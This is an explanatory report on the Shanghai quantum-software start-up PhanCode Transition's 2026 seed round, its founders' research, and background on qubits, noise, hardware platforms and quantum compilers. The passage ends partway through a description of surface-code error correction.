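# PhanCode Transition's seed round and its plan to combine quantum computing with AI

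## The July 2026 announcement and the terms needed to read it

PhanCode Transition (上海幻码跃迁量子科技有限公司) is a Shanghai start-up that plans to write software for quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of things like single atoms, particles of light or superconducting circuits. On 14 July 2026 it announced that it had raised "tens of millions of yuan" in a seed round, an early investment in a company that usually has little to sell yet. L2F, a founders' fund of the Chinese investment firm Lighthouse Capital (光源资本), led the round, and Yunqi Capital (云启资本) and Xiaomiao Langcheng (小苗朗程) also invested. Lighthouse had also incubated PhanCode, meaning that it helped set up the company.

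ChinaVenture (投中网), in *幻码跃迁完成数千万元种子轮融资* (2026), listed four main uses for the money: hiring a core team, developing a full set of quantum software, researching quantum AI, and building an industry "ecosystem" across different makes of quantum computer. It reported that the company had completed the round "recently", so 14 July is the date of the news and the money may have arrived earlier.

The Chinese phrase for the amount, 数千万元, means several tens of millions of yuan, which could be anything from about 20 million to 90 million. The Quantum Insider's *Taiyi Quantum Raises $42 Million to Advance Neutral-Atom Quantum Computing*, a report on another Shanghai company's 2026 round, equates 300 million yuan with about $42 million. At that rate, roughly 7.1 yuan to the dollar, PhanCode raised between about $2.8 million and $12.6 million. The official rate on the day may have differed a little,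 but the effect would be small compared with the width of that range. No exact sum or valuation has come to light.

### The plan and the people

PhanCode's plan has three layers. The bottom layer is system software that lets a quantum program run on several kinds of quantum processor. In the second layer, PhanCode wants to offer algorithms for industry, such as quantum machine learning and combinatorial optimisation (picking the best of a huge number of possible arrangements, such as delivery routes), intended for finance, medicine and materials. The third layer is AI tools for research and development, in the form of agents that help people write and run quantum programs.

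The stated aim is to turn this varied hardware into computing power that industrial customers can call on, evaluate and verify. Evaluation and verification are the harder requirements to meet. A customer who can evaluate a quantum result can also compare it with what an ordinary computer would have produced for the same money, and at present the ordinary computer often does better.

The chief executive is Yao Hongshun (幺宏顺), who worked at the quantum computing institute of the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he helped develop core modules of Paddle Quantum, a toolkit for quantum machine learning. The company also presents him as one of the first researchers in China to get algorithms working on a superconducting quantum computer built in-house. Zhu Chenghong is chief architect, and Wang Xin and Liu Jinguo are chief scientists. Wu Wenting (吴文婷) writes in *幻码跃迁获数千万元种子轮融资，聚焦量子计算与AI融合创新谋发展*,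 an article on the business-news site ITBear, that the technical team came from places including Harvard, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and QuEra, an American maker of neutral-atom computers. Wu also credits the team with experience of superconducting and neutral-atom machines and of national research projects.

Two academic papers are good evidence that the scientists know the field, but they are not evidence about anything the company has built. *Quantum Compiler Design for Qubit Mapping and Routing* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the software that fits programs to quantum hardware. Zhu Chenghong is a joint first author and Wang Xin is the corresponding author, both at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) lists Liu at the same campus. Both papers came out before the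 announcement, and neither lists PhanCode as an affiliation.

### The sources

Nearly everything public about PhanCode goes back to a single text. Lighthouse Capital wrote it, and 36Kr, a Chinese news site for technology and business, carried it. Lighthouse has a stake in the company looking good, so its text is a reliable guide to what PhanCode intends and a weak one to how well any of it works. The agreement between Chinese outlets adds little. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *幻码跃迁完成数千万元种子轮融资*, repeats the investors and the four uses of the money almost word for word and stops there. In English there is China Money Network's *Quantum Startup PhanCode Transition Secures Millions in Seed Funding*, the source of the company's English name, which puts everything after its first sentence behind a paywall. (Machine translations of the Chinese name also produce "Magic Code Leap" and "Code Leap".)

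Accounts also differ in their details, and where they do, the more modest version is safer to rely on. Lighthouse reports that Yao took part in developing the core Paddle Quantum modules, while Wu's ITBear article reports that he led their development. The ITBear article also leaves quantum AI out of the uses of the money, which is odd for a company that advertises a merger of quantum computing and AI. It credits PhanCode with technical capability along the "full chain", from optimising algorithms through adapting them to hardware to solutions for particular industries, but names no product, customer or test result.

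That ITBear article, from 15 July 2026, is also the newest item about the company. Searches for PhanCode's name on the web, in the news and among research preprints up to early December found no company website, product, paper or further funding round. Five months without news is normal for a company at this stage, but it means the plan has to be judged on the team's earlier research and on what other groups have achieved.

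### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of the two until someone measures it. Physicists write the combination as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two definite states and α and β are complex numbers, called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the combination.

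Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and N qubits have 2^N. Popular accounts usually attribute the power of quantum computers to this growth. In *量子计算*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Wu Yefan (吴叶凡) (2026) quotes the physicist Yin Zhangqi of the Beijing Institute of Technology as saying that ten qubits can handle 1,024 possibilities at once, while a classical computer must work through them one at a time. This is right about the amplitudes, but it can mislead, because measuring the ten qubits returns only one string of ten digits. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. Other experts in the report add that quantum computers speed up some calculations but do not make any uncomputable problem computable.

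A gate is an elementary operation on one or two qubits that changes their amplitudes. A circuit is a quantum program written as an ordered list of gates and measurements. For example, a short circuit might start with two qubits in the state 00. A rotation takes the first qubit from |0⟩ to an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩. A controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, then flips the second qubit if the first is 1, which puts the pair in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring both qubits gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The qubits are entangled, which here means that neither has a definite value of its own before measurement, but the two results always agree.

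Users learn almost nothing from one run of that circuit, since many other circuits could also have produced a single 00. So they repeat a circuit hundreds or thousands of times and study the statistics. Each repetition is called a "shot". Shots add to the resources a quantum calculation needs, but some claims about speed leave them out.

### Noise, logical qubits and fault tolerance

Qubits are fragile, and vibration, heat or even a stray cosmic ray can ruin their state, according to Zimubang's (字母榜) Chinese technology commentary *量子计算，正在开启孙宇晨们的“末日倒计时”* (2026). Engineers call all such disturbances noise. Some noise affects qubits even while they are waiting, and a qubit's coherence time is how long it holds its state. Other noise comes from the gates, which never work exactly as intended. Fidelity measures how close a real gate comes to the ideal one, with 100% being perfect.

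Errors accumulate quickly even at a gate fidelity of 99.5%. If fidelity is taken as a rough measure of the chance that a gate works, and gates fail independently, a circuit with 100 such gates runs without an error about 61% of the time, since 0.995 to the power of 100 is 0.61. With 1,000 gates, it does so less than 1% of the time. Zimubang gives a two-qubit fidelity of 99.921% for Helios, a machine from the American-British company Quantinuum, which would let a 1,000-gate circuit succeed about 45% of the time. A difference of about 0.4 percentage points therefore determines whether a circuit of that length is worth running. Many useful algorithms need millions of gates or more, and no likely improvement in hardware alone would make circuits that long reliable.

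A physical qubit is a single device, such as an atom or a superconducting circuit. A logical qubit stores its information redundantly across several physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors. The simplest version uses three, with 000 standing for 0 and 111 for 1. Reading the three values directly would destroy the stored combination of 0 and 1, so the machine checks only whether the first and second qubits match and whether the second and third match. If the first pair differs and the second pair matches, the first qubit has flipped, and the machine can flip it back without revealing whether the logical qubit holds 0 or 1.

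The scheme fails only if two or more of the three qubits flip. If each physical qubit has a 1% chance of flipping, this happens about 0.03% of the time, so using three qubits instead of one makes the error more than thirty times rarer. Real codes are more elaborate because qubits can have errors other than flips and the checks themselves use noisy gates.

Counts of logical qubits therefore mean little without an error rate. Helios has 98 physical qubits and, according to Zimubang, has encoded 48 logical ones. The same 98 could encode fewer logical qubits with more protection for each. Zimubang also reports that IBM and the University of Chicago reached 70 logical qubits in an experiment in July 2026, and that Quantinuum is aiming for 100 with its next machine, Sol, in 2027. The commentary follows the writer Thomas Black in treating 100 as the threshold for commercial use, but this is one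 commentator's round number, and different problems need very different numbers of logical qubits.

A computer is fault-tolerant if it corrects its parts' errors faster than they build up, so that it computes reliably. People's Daily (人民日报), in *从实验室到产业化，量子计算离我们还有多远* (2026), describes fault tolerance as the last of three stages. Quantum computers must first beat classical ones at some task, then use logical qubits for work of scientific value, such as simulating molecules for new drugs, and finally become general machines that find and correct their own errors. According to the article, the first stage is complete and the field is moving from the second to the third.

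Its example of the first stage is a recent experiment by BlueQubit, an American quantum software company, on IBM's Nighthawk processor. The processor took 19 seconds to draw a million samples from the output of random circuits, a task the team estimated would take the best supercomputer about 110 years. People often call such results "quantum advantage", but the stricter meaning is that a quantum computer does a stated task better than the best known classical method, with all resources counted. Such estimates can shrink when somebody finds a better classical method. Yin told *Science and Technology Daily* that every experiment of this sort so far had used a highly customised mathematical problem.

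Lu Chaoyang, a physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China, was blunter in the same report. He thinks the field is still at an early stage and claims that quantum products already serve AI, finance or medicine do not hold up. He was speaking about the industry in general in June 2026, three weeks before PhanCode's news, but his warning is relevant to the company's plan to build software to support "fault-tolerant operation, large-scale deployment and industrial application". PhanCode is preparing for machines that mostly do not exist yet. Starting early is reasonable because the software will take years to write, but customers cannot test the most ambitious part of the plan today.

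### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to work towards a goal with little supervision. It plans steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a testing program, checks the results and tries again if something went wrong. An agent that writes code also runs it to see whether it works, whereas a chatbot leaves that to the user.

Liu's group has built a concrete example of this, although it is ordinary software and not a quantum program. Many hard optimisation problems have specialised solvers, but each solver accepts only one form of problem. A *reduction* rewrites a problem in the form that another solver accepts, then converts the solution back. Pan and colleagues used AI agents to build a library of reductions. A mathematician proposes a new reduction in mathematical language, without programming, and a maintainer approves it. One agent then writes and submits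 the code. Another sends out three sub-agents with read-only access to the code. One checks that nothing is missing, one reviews the code's quality, and one has agents try the software as users would. The code also goes through conventional tests, and a human makes the final decision. In about three months, this process produced 265 reductions among 190 types of problem, in about 170,000 lines of code.

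The team credited the result to what they call the harness, the rules, tests and feedback that keep agents on track. They reserved four jobs for people: choosing which reductions to add, verifying that the algorithms are correct, constructing the standard examples and authorising each addition to the library. PhanCode could sensibly copy this pattern, but it depends on tests that are reliable and easy to run. Such tests are harder to create in quantum computing, where a faulty program and a noisy processor can produce the same bad statistics.

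Agents could in principle do much of the work in quantum computing. *When AI meets quantum information*, a July 2026 review, describes systems that break a research task into parts, run experiments and refine the results. In the benchmarks it covers, language models were reasonably good at building basic circuits but weaker at deeper reasoning about algorithms and at tuning a program for particular hardware. PhanCode's bottom layer is supposed to handle the hardware part of the problem.

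### Four kinds of processor

The qubits in a superconducting processor are tiny circuits on a chip, kept close to absolute zero. The processor performs a gate in 10 to 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The circuits cannot move, and each can interact only with its neighbours.

A trapped-ion processor suspends charged atoms in a vacuum with electromagnetic fields and operates on them with lasers. Its gates are slow, taking 1 to 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) each. Any two ions in the same trap can interact directly, and larger machines move ions between zones or traps.

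A neutral-atom processor holds uncharged atoms in focused laser beams called optical tweezers. A gate takes 0.2 to 5 microseconds. Atoms must be close together to interact, but the tweezers can move them next to different atoms.

A photonic processor stores its qubits in light, for instance in a photon's polarisation or path. These qubits travel at the speed of light through optics that determine which of them can meet. Photons barely affect one another, so two-qubit gates are hard to build, however fast the light travels.

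Zhu and colleagues collected representative figures in 2025 for all of these except photonics:

| | Superconducting | Trapped-ion | Neutral-atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per gate | 10–100 nanoseconds | 1–100 microseconds | 0.2–5 microseconds |
| Direct connections | Neighbours only | All pairs within a trap | Changeable, by moving atoms |
| Physical movement of qubits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence time | 300 microseconds | 5,500 seconds | About 40 seconds |
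| Two-qubit gate fidelity | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Gates at the same time | Moderate | Few | Many |

The top row alone does not rank the technologies, because coherence time also limits how many gates a qubit can run. A superconducting qubit that holds its state for 300 microseconds has time for only 3,000 gates of 100 nanoseconds each, while an ion with the coherence time in the table has time for 55 million gates even at 100 microseconds each. In practice, gate errors would ruin the result long before 55 million gates, and the best figures for each technology come from different experiments. Speed matters more when a program is long and needs many shots. A million gates in sequence, repeated a thousand times, would take under two minutes at 100 nanoseconds per gate and more than a day at 100 microseconds.

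Limited connectivity also adds errors. To run a gate between two distant qubits on a superconducting chip, the software must first bring their states together with SWAP gates, which exchange the states of two neighbouring qubits. Each SWAP takes three CNOTs, so at 99.5% fidelity per CNOT, one SWAP adds an error of about 1.5% before the intended gate starts. Ions in one trap don't need these SWAPs, but only a few gates can run at once. Neutral atoms allow many gates in parallel, but the software has to plan how the atoms move.

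Neutral atoms are unusually flexible because they can be moved. *A Neutral Atom-Based Hybrid Classical-Quantum Approach for the Entanglement Routing Problem* (2026) points out that users can change the layout of the atoms from one shot to the next, so for some optimisation problems the layout can match the structure of the problem. Atoms can also travel between zones within a machine. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes demonstrated designs with separate zones for storing qubits, entangling them and reading them out. Unlike a program for a superconducting chip, a program for such a machine has to schedule the atoms' movements.

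No quantum computing technology yet leads on every measure, according to People's Daily. The newspaper considers trapped ions and superconducting circuits the most mature, and says both can run circuits on around a hundred qubits and several thousand gates deep. It counts semiconductor quantum dots, which use the spin of electrons on a chip, as a fifth route that is still catching up. The lack of a clear leader is the best reason for a software company to support several kinds of machine. Doing so is difficult, though, because a program that suits one can be a poor fit for another.

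## Fitting a program to different quantum processors

A compiler turns a quantum program into operations that a particular processor can carry out. PhanCode's bottom layer would have to compile the same program for several kinds of processor. Researchers have written dozens of quantum compilers, but most serve only one kind of hardware. Some of a compiler's work is much the same for every processor, but the rest depends heavily on how the machine brings its qubits together.

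### The steps of compilation

In their survey, Zhu and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. The first, circuit synthesis, rewrites an algorithm using only the gates that the target processor can perform, its native gates. A superconducting chip may have the CNOT as a native gate. Neutral-atom machines usually have the controlled-Z, or CZ, which changes the sign of the amplitude of 11 and leaves the other three unchanged. A compiler can turn a CZ into a CNOT by adding a Hadamard gate, a standard single-qubit gate, before and after it on the second qubit. It can also turn the native two-qubit gates of trapped ions into CNOTs by adding a few single-qubit gates.

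Single-qubit gates are usually fast and accurate, so this translation adds little time or error. In *From QCCD Trapped-Ion Hardware to Quantum Compilers*, Schmid, Eisinger and colleagues (2026) explain that on some ion machines one type of rotation needs no pulse of its own, because the control software can adjust the phase of later pulses instead.

The next step is logical optimisation, which shortens the circuit before the compiler takes into account where the qubits sit. For example, the compiler can delete two identical CNOTs in a row because they cancel out. It may also reduce the circuit's depth, the number of time steps the circuit needs when independent gates run at the same time.

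Neither of these tasks depends much on the hardware. Ion compilers commonly borrow synthesis from software that others wrote for different machines, so Schmid and colleagues don't cover it in detail. PhanCode could likewise write or borrow this part once and use it for every processor.

The final task, mapping and scheduling, differs between machines. The compiler assigns each program qubit to a physical one, adds the operations that bring interacting qubits together (called routing), and decides when each gate runs.

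### What one missing connection costs

Suppose three superconducting qubits, A, B and C, sit in a line, and a program needs a CNOT between A and C. They aren't neighbours, so the compiler first swaps the states of A and B, which takes three CNOTs. With ordinary bits a and b, the first CNOT replaces b with a⊕b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The second replaces a with b, and the third replaces a⊕b with a. A's original state is now in B, next to C, so the intended CNOT can run.

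One gate has become four, so at 99.5% fidelity per gate, the chance of success falls from 99.5% to about 98.0%. A circuit with 100 such gates now has 400, and its chance of running without an error falls from about 61% to about 13%. Moving the states back after every gate would bring the total to 700 CNOTs and reduce the chance of success to 3%. Compilers therefore leave the states where they end up and keep a record of where each program qubit is.

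A "bridge" is another way to do the same gate. It also takes four CNOTs, alternating between the pairs B–C and A–B, but it leaves every state in its original place. If A and C must interact again soon, the SWAP is better, because their next gate will need only one CNOT. If B and C interact next, the bridge is better, because the SWAP would have separated them.

These choices multiply in a long program. Finding the best mapping is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a practical time. One exact formulation in the survey has a search space of 2 to the power of n × m × g, for n program qubits, m physical qubits and g CNOTs. With ten program qubits, ten physical qubits and 20 CNOTs, the size of that space is a number with more than 600 digits.

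Compilers for larger circuits therefore use heuristics, rules that find a good answer quickly without any guarantee that it is the best. The compiler draws the circuit as a graph of which gates must wait for which others. It runs every gate that is ready and whose qubits are adjacent. When it gets stuck, it picks a SWAP that brings waiting partners closer, often looking a few layers ahead. (Some newer compilers replace these hand-written rules with trained models.)

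SABRE, a widely used heuristic from 2019, chooses starting positions by routing the circuit forwards, then routing it backwards from the final positions. The positions at the end of the backward pass become the starting positions for the actual routing, so they reflect the whole circuit and not only its first few gates. According to the survey, starting positions matter less as circuits get longer and routing accounts for most of the overhead.

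### Newer hardware figures

Routing reduces a program's chance of success less when gates are more accurate, and some of the survey's figures now look conservative. In late 2024, Google reported an average two-qubit error of 0.33% for its superconducting Willow chip, a fidelity of about 99.7%. At that error rate, the 400-gate version of the example would succeed about 27% of the time instead of 13%. At the 99.921% fidelity reported for the ion machine Helios, it would succeed about 73% of the time.

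*Compiler Framework for 3D Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the fidelity of parallel CZ gates on neutral atoms above 99.5%, the same figure as in the survey. Machine size has changed more. The survey mentions machines operating with up to 289 atoms, while *ZAP* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites systems with thousands.

The survey lists a coherence time of about 40 seconds for neutral atoms, but ZAP's model of a working processor uses 1.5 seconds. A compiler that relied on the longer figure would allow far more waiting than such a machine could tolerate.

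### Moving ions between traps

A single ion trap can't keep adding ions indefinitely. Ions interact through their shared vibrations, which become harder to separate as the chain gets longer. In one simulation study described in the survey, raising the capacity of each trap from 20 to 35 ions tripled the error rate.

Larger machines therefore link several small traps in a design called a quantum charge-coupled device, or QCCD. To bring distant ions together, the machine splits one ion from its chain, moves it and merges it into another chain, a process called a shuttle. A representative shuttle takes 165 microseconds (80 for the split, 5 for the move and 80 for the merge), and crossing a three-way junction adds another 100.

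The ion keeps its quantum state as it moves, but the movement heats the ions, and the extra vibration makes later gates less accurate. Only an ion at the end of a chain can leave it, so an ion in the middle must first change places with its neighbours. Some machines can do this by physically rotating a pair of ions, which avoids the gate errors of a SWAP. Otherwise the compiler has to use three two-qubit gates to perform each SWAP.

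A compiler for superconducting chips can't handle shuttling directly, because it relies on a fixed map of which qubits are connected, and every shuttle changes that map.

### S-SYNC

*S-SYNC* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the map fixed by mapping places instead of ions. The map includes every place that can hold an ion, whether occupied or empty, and lines join the places whose contents can be exchanged. Zhu Chenghong, now PhanCode's chief architect, is a joint first author of the paper, and Wang Xin, one of the company's chief scientists, is a corresponding author.

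The compiler then needs only one kind of move, which the team calls a "generic swap". Exchanging two ions in the same trap is an ordinary SWAP gate. Exchanging an ion with an empty place in another trap is a shuttle. Exchanging an ion with an empty place beside it shifts the gap along the chain, so a new ion can enter at the end. Because the places and lines never change, the team can adapt search methods from compilers for superconducting processors.

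Each line carries a weight that stands for cost. An exchange between neighbours in one trap costs 0.001, a shuttle along a straight path costs 1, and each junction on the way adds another 1. When no waiting gate can run, S-SYNC lists the possible generic swaps and gives each a score:

score = min over waiting gates [decay × (distance + penalty)] + weight of the move

Distance is the lowest total weight of any path between a gate's two qubits after the move. The penalty is the number of full traps, since these can block the way. Decay is slightly above 1 if one of the gate's qubits has moved recently, which makes the compiler less likely to move the same ion back and forth. S-SYNC makes the move with the lowest score and repeats this until every gate has run. It examines only short paths to keep the computing time manageable.

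S-SYNC chooses the ions' starting positions by a similar logic. In the main tests, it gathered the ions into as few traps as it could while leaving a free place in each. It used the places near the ends of each trap for ions that would soon have to interact with ions in other traps, so that they could leave without SWAPs.

Zhu and colleagues compared S-SYNC with two earlier compilers. One, by Murali and colleagues in 2020, places qubits greedily in the order the program uses them and keeps two places free in every trap. The other is a 2024 shuttling method by Dai and colleagues. The test circuits had 24 to 66 qubits:

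| Circuit | Qubits | Two-qubit gates | Typical interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder (adds two numbers) | 66 | 545 | Short distance |
| QAOA (an optimisation method) | 64 | 1,260 | Neighbours |
| Alternating layers (used in machine learning) | 64 | 1,260 | Neighbours |
| Bernstein–Vazirani (finds a hidden string of bits) | 65 | 64 | Long distance |
| Quantum Fourier transform, small | 24 | 552 | Long distance |
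| Quantum Fourier transform, large | 64 | 4,032 | Long distance |
| Heisenberg model (simulates magnetism) | 48 | 13,536 | Long distance |

On average, S-SYNC needed 3.69 times fewer shuttles and raised the success rate by a factor of 1.73. It also used 68.5% fewer SWAP gates than Dai's method and 54.9% fewer than Murali's.

The gains varied widely between circuits. The adder needed up to 90.2% fewer shuttles, a tenfold cut, while the average cut was 21.6% for the machine-learning circuit and only 10.9% for the Fourier transform. A 10.9% cut is a factor of 1.12, so a few very good cases probably account for much of the 3.69 average. S-SYNC did not use fewer SWAPs than Dai's method on the Bernstein–Vazirani circuit, and on some trap layouts it gave the large Fourier transform a slightly lower success rate than the older compilers did.

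The team simulated all of this on a laptop and did not run the compiled circuits on an ion machine. They calculated success by multiplying estimated gate fidelities, each of the form F = 1 − Γτ − A(2n̄ + 1), where Γ is the background heating rate, τ is the gate time, n̄ is the vibration added by transport, and A is a factor that grows with the length of the chain. Real machines have other sources of error, so the comparison between compilers is more reliable than any predicted success rate. Some of the success rates were also low to begin with. A program whose success rate rises from 1% to 1.73% needs somewhat fewer repetitions but is still unreliable.

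In the simulations, packing ions into fewer traps reduced the number of shuttles but made chains longer and gates slower. In the model, the main type of gate takes about 106 microseconds in a chain of 12 ions and 239 in a chain of 22. Packing can therefore lower the chance of success, so a compiler that counts only shuttles may pick the worse plan.

### Other compilers for ions

Bach, Safro and Younis (2025), at the University of Delaware and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, developed a similar map in *Efficient Compilation for Shuttling Trapped-Ion Machines via the Position Graph Architectural Abstraction*. They acknowledge the resemblance to S-SYNC but object that S-SYNC doesn't try to resolve congestion when a machine is full of ions. The objection follows from S-SYNC's rules, which allow an ion to shuttle only into an empty place. The penalty for full traps makes congestion less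 likely, but it can't create space once there is none.

Their own compiler can fill every trap. With six traps of 17 ions each, it could handle a circuit of 102 qubits, while the best existing tool they considered could handle only 85. On the circuits that tool did finish, the new compiler's schedules ran 1.45 times faster on average and up to four times faster. These speedups can't be compared with S-SYNC's 3.69, which is based on the number of shuttles rather than running time and comes from different test conditions.

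Zhu and Wang's group has since written *MUSS-TI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a compiler for ion traps linked by optical fibre. It treats the zones of a trap like the levels of a computer's memory. When the busiest zone fills up, the compiler moves out the ion that has gone unused for longest, just as an operating system clears old data from fast memory. The group reports 41.74% fewer shuttles on circuits of 30 to 32 qubits and 73.38% fewer on circuits of 117 to 128 qubits. Schmid and colleagues, who are outside the group, include MUSS-TI among their representative compilers for linked traps.

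Schmid's team also tested how much the layout of an ion machine affects the compiler's task. With random circuits, the routing cost grew roughly with the cube of the number of qubits when the traps formed a line, and roughly with the square when they formed a grid. Doubling the qubits would thus multiply the cost by about eight on a line and four on a grid. (The two costs count different operations, so only the growth rates are comparable.)

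For a 41-qubit circuit that moves an error-protected state from one place to another, adding a second processing zone to the line increased SWAPs by about a third when each zone held only two ions. The team suspects that its compiler may be partly responsible for the increase. When each zone held ten individually controlled ions, the second zone reduced SWAPs by a third. Even within one technology, a compiler that suits one layout can fail to use the advantages of another.

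### Moving atoms with light

Neutral-atom machines hold their atoms in a fixed pattern of light traps. A second set of beams can pick up atoms and put them down elsewhere. These beams form rows and columns, and each row or column moves as a unit. Two rows can't cross, and neither can two columns. The compiler has to sort the moves into groups that obey these rules, and any move that would break them waits for a later round.

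Moving an atom takes much longer than running a gate. According to the survey, atoms stay entangled when moved at up to 0.55 micrometres per microsecond. At that speed, an atom takes about 36 microseconds to travel 20 micrometres, a typical distance between zones. This is about a hundred times as long as the 0.36-microsecond gate in ZAP's model. But a SWAP on these machines takes three CZ gates and 18 other operations, so moving the atom is often still the better choice.

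In machines with separate zones, one laser performs the two-qubit gates by lighting up a whole zone. An idle atom left in the light suffers an error of about 0.25% per pulse in ZAP's model. Moving it out and back takes four transfers between fixed and moving traps, each with an error of about 0.1%, or about 0.4% in total. If we ignore the time the move takes, removing the atom is therefore better only when it would be idle for two or more pulses. Earlier compilers either always kept idle atoms in the zone or always removed them, while ZAP can do either, depending on the case.

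ZAP's main advantage is speed. It plans each stage once instead of searching repeatedly for a better arrangement, and on a laptop it compiled a 100-qubit circuit in under 0.1 seconds. Huang and colleagues report that other compilers needed minutes or hours, and that ZAP's estimated fidelity was competitive with theirs or better. Wang Jingbo of the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences worked on both ZAP and S-SYNC, so the two teams overlap.

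Two years later, Huang Chen, ZAP's joint first author, helped write a successor, Piqasso, for atoms arranged in three-dimensional stacks. Two atoms can meet by making short vertical hops instead of travelling across a wide plane, and an atom whose path is blocked can go over the obstacle. In tests on 34 circuits, ZAP moved atoms 2.1 times as far as Piqasso did, and 32 of the circuits ran faster with Piqasso. Huang and colleagues argue that developers can't simply extend a compiler designed for a flat plane to three dimensions, because it doesn't account for layers or for beams that pass through several of them. A hardware change within one technology can therefore force a software company to rewrite much of its compiler.

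Satoh and Yoshida (2026), in *A Neutral-Atom Quantum Compiler with Application-Specific Layout and Hub-Assisted Shuttling*, assume another kind of machine, with only one zone and a laser that can be aimed at individual atoms. Their compiler adds a few empty traps as stopovers and chooses between SWAPs and movement for each gate. Without the stopovers, it failed to finish some circuits in a practical time, including one with only nine qubits. With them, it took seconds to minutes and used no SWAPs in any circuit it completed.

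The estimated fidelity of the hardest circuit rose by up to a factor of 1,000 but was still low. The assumption about lasers also matters, since the survey gives a fidelity of 92.5% for gates with individually aimed lasers and 99.5% for gates with lasers that light a whole zone. Like S-SYNC, all three atom compilers rely on calculated fidelities, and each suits a different machine.

### Yao.jl

Liu Jinguo, PhanCode's other chief scientist, has worked on higher-level software that programmers use to describe and test circuits. He, Luo Xiuzhe and two other physicists created Yao.jl, an open-source framework for designing quantum algorithms in the programming language Julia. Its name comes from 幺正, Chinese for "unitary", a mathematical property that all quantum gates share.

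Yao.jl represents a circuit as a tree of blocks. A block may be a single gate or a large piece of a program, and users can repeat it, combine it with others or change its parameters without rewriting the rest. Yao.jl simulates the circuit on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip.

Yao.jl is especially useful for circuits with adjustable parameters. Tuning the parameters requires calculating how each one affects the result, and the usual method for neural networks stores intermediate results to do this. Because quantum gates are reversible, Yao.jl can instead recover earlier states by running the circuit backwards, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the circuit.

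Simulating a quantum circuit by storing every amplitude at standard precision takes about 17 gigabytes of memory for 30 qubits and more than 17 terabytes for 40. For small circuits, PhanCode could use a simulator such as Yao.jl to check that a compiled program still does what the original did. Yao.jl is good evidence that Liu can build software that other researchers use, but simulating a circuit doesn't solve the routing problems of a real machine.

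### The case for a cross-platform layer

A common description of the hardware allows methods developed for one type of quantum processor to be used on another. Compilers for superconducting chips are the most mature, and both S-SYNC and the position graph describe ion traps in a form that those compilers' methods can handle. A shared layer also lets customers change machines without rewriting their programs.

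It could also help them choose a machine, but that is harder because, according to the survey, existing benchmarks don't allow fair comparisons between platforms. PhanCode would need better benchmarks to keep its promise of computing power that customers can evaluate.

A simple description of a quantum processor can leave out the overhead that matters most. Bringing two qubits together might take three CNOTs on a chip, 165 microseconds and some heating in an ion machine, or 36 microseconds in an atom array. Bach and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating every qubit in an ion machine as connected to every other. An optimiser that assumes this can't distinguish near pairs from distant ones. It may remove a few quick single-qubit gates but add several slow shuttles, which a later step can only partly undo.

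Compilers can lose other useful hardware details in the same way. Neutral-atom machines can perform some three-qubit gates directly, but a compiler that first breaks everything into two-qubit gates may lose that advantage. In ion machines, errors from poor calibration depend on where an ion is rather than which ion it is, so a compiler that tracks only the ions will miss them.

The sensible compromise is to share the upper steps and write separate lower steps for each machine. Schmid and colleagues describe a way to do this with MLIR, a toolkit from conventional computing in which a program passes through several levels of description, each closer to the hardware. The toolkit saves work, but developers have to write the levels specific to each platform, and those for trapped ions are still under development. In their own survey, Zhu and Wang also call for compilers that account for each platform's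 gates, connections and noise. In practice, "cross-platform" software would be a set of compilers with a common front end, and a small company would have to maintain all of them.

### Who controls the lowest level

PhanCode would also need access to the laser pulses, microwave signals and electrode voltages that carry out a program's gates. Hardware makers have good reasons to restrict that access. The settings drift and need frequent recalibration, and a badly designed pulse can ruin results that customers will blame on the machine. Detailed control data may also reveal how a maker gets its performance, and a good compiler is part of what it sells. IBM withdrew pulse-level control of its processors in February 2025, so its customers now have to work with gates.

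Gate-level access is enough for much of the work on a superconducting chip, because an outside compiler can still choose the qubits and insert the SWAPs. It's less useful on a machine that moves its qubits. If an ion-trap company accepts only a circuit and plans the shuttling itself, a customer can't use S-SYNC's schedule.

One way for PhanCode to enter this layer is to partner with hardware makers. Four of the eight researchers behind the Munich and Mainz study are affiliated with neQxt, a German company that develops ion-trap computers, and the team concludes that designing hardware and compilers together is "a requirement rather than an option". This supports PhanCode's belief that the lower layer is valuable, but it also makes it harder for the company to stay independent of hardware makers, because it would need close technical cooperation with several of them, including some that compete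 with one another.

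## Correcting errors and estimating what a program will cost

According to Lighthouse, PhanCode's software will support fault-tolerant machines through "error correction interfaces", operation scheduling and resource evaluation. An interface would send error-check measurements from the processor to a decoder, the classical software that works out which errors have occurred. It would then return the decoder's results in time for the next gate that needs them. Scheduling would fit the program's gates around the constant error checks. Resource evaluation would estimate how many qubits a program needs, and for how long, before a customer pays to run it. PhanCode has published no design for any of these, but how error correction works determines much of what each would have to do.

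### One correction cycle

Storing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 protects only against flips. Qubits also suffer phase errors, which turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The surface code, one of the most mature ways to correct both, arranges data qubits in a square grid with check qubits between them. Half of the check qubits detect flips and the other half detect phase errors. To encode a logical 0, the machine sets every data qubit to 0 and measures the phase checks, which puts the whole grid into a valid state of the code. It then repeats this cycle:

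1. Each check qubit interacts with the data qubits around it, up to four of them, and the machine measures the check qubit. A flip check shows whether an even or odd number of its neighbours are 1, but not which ones.
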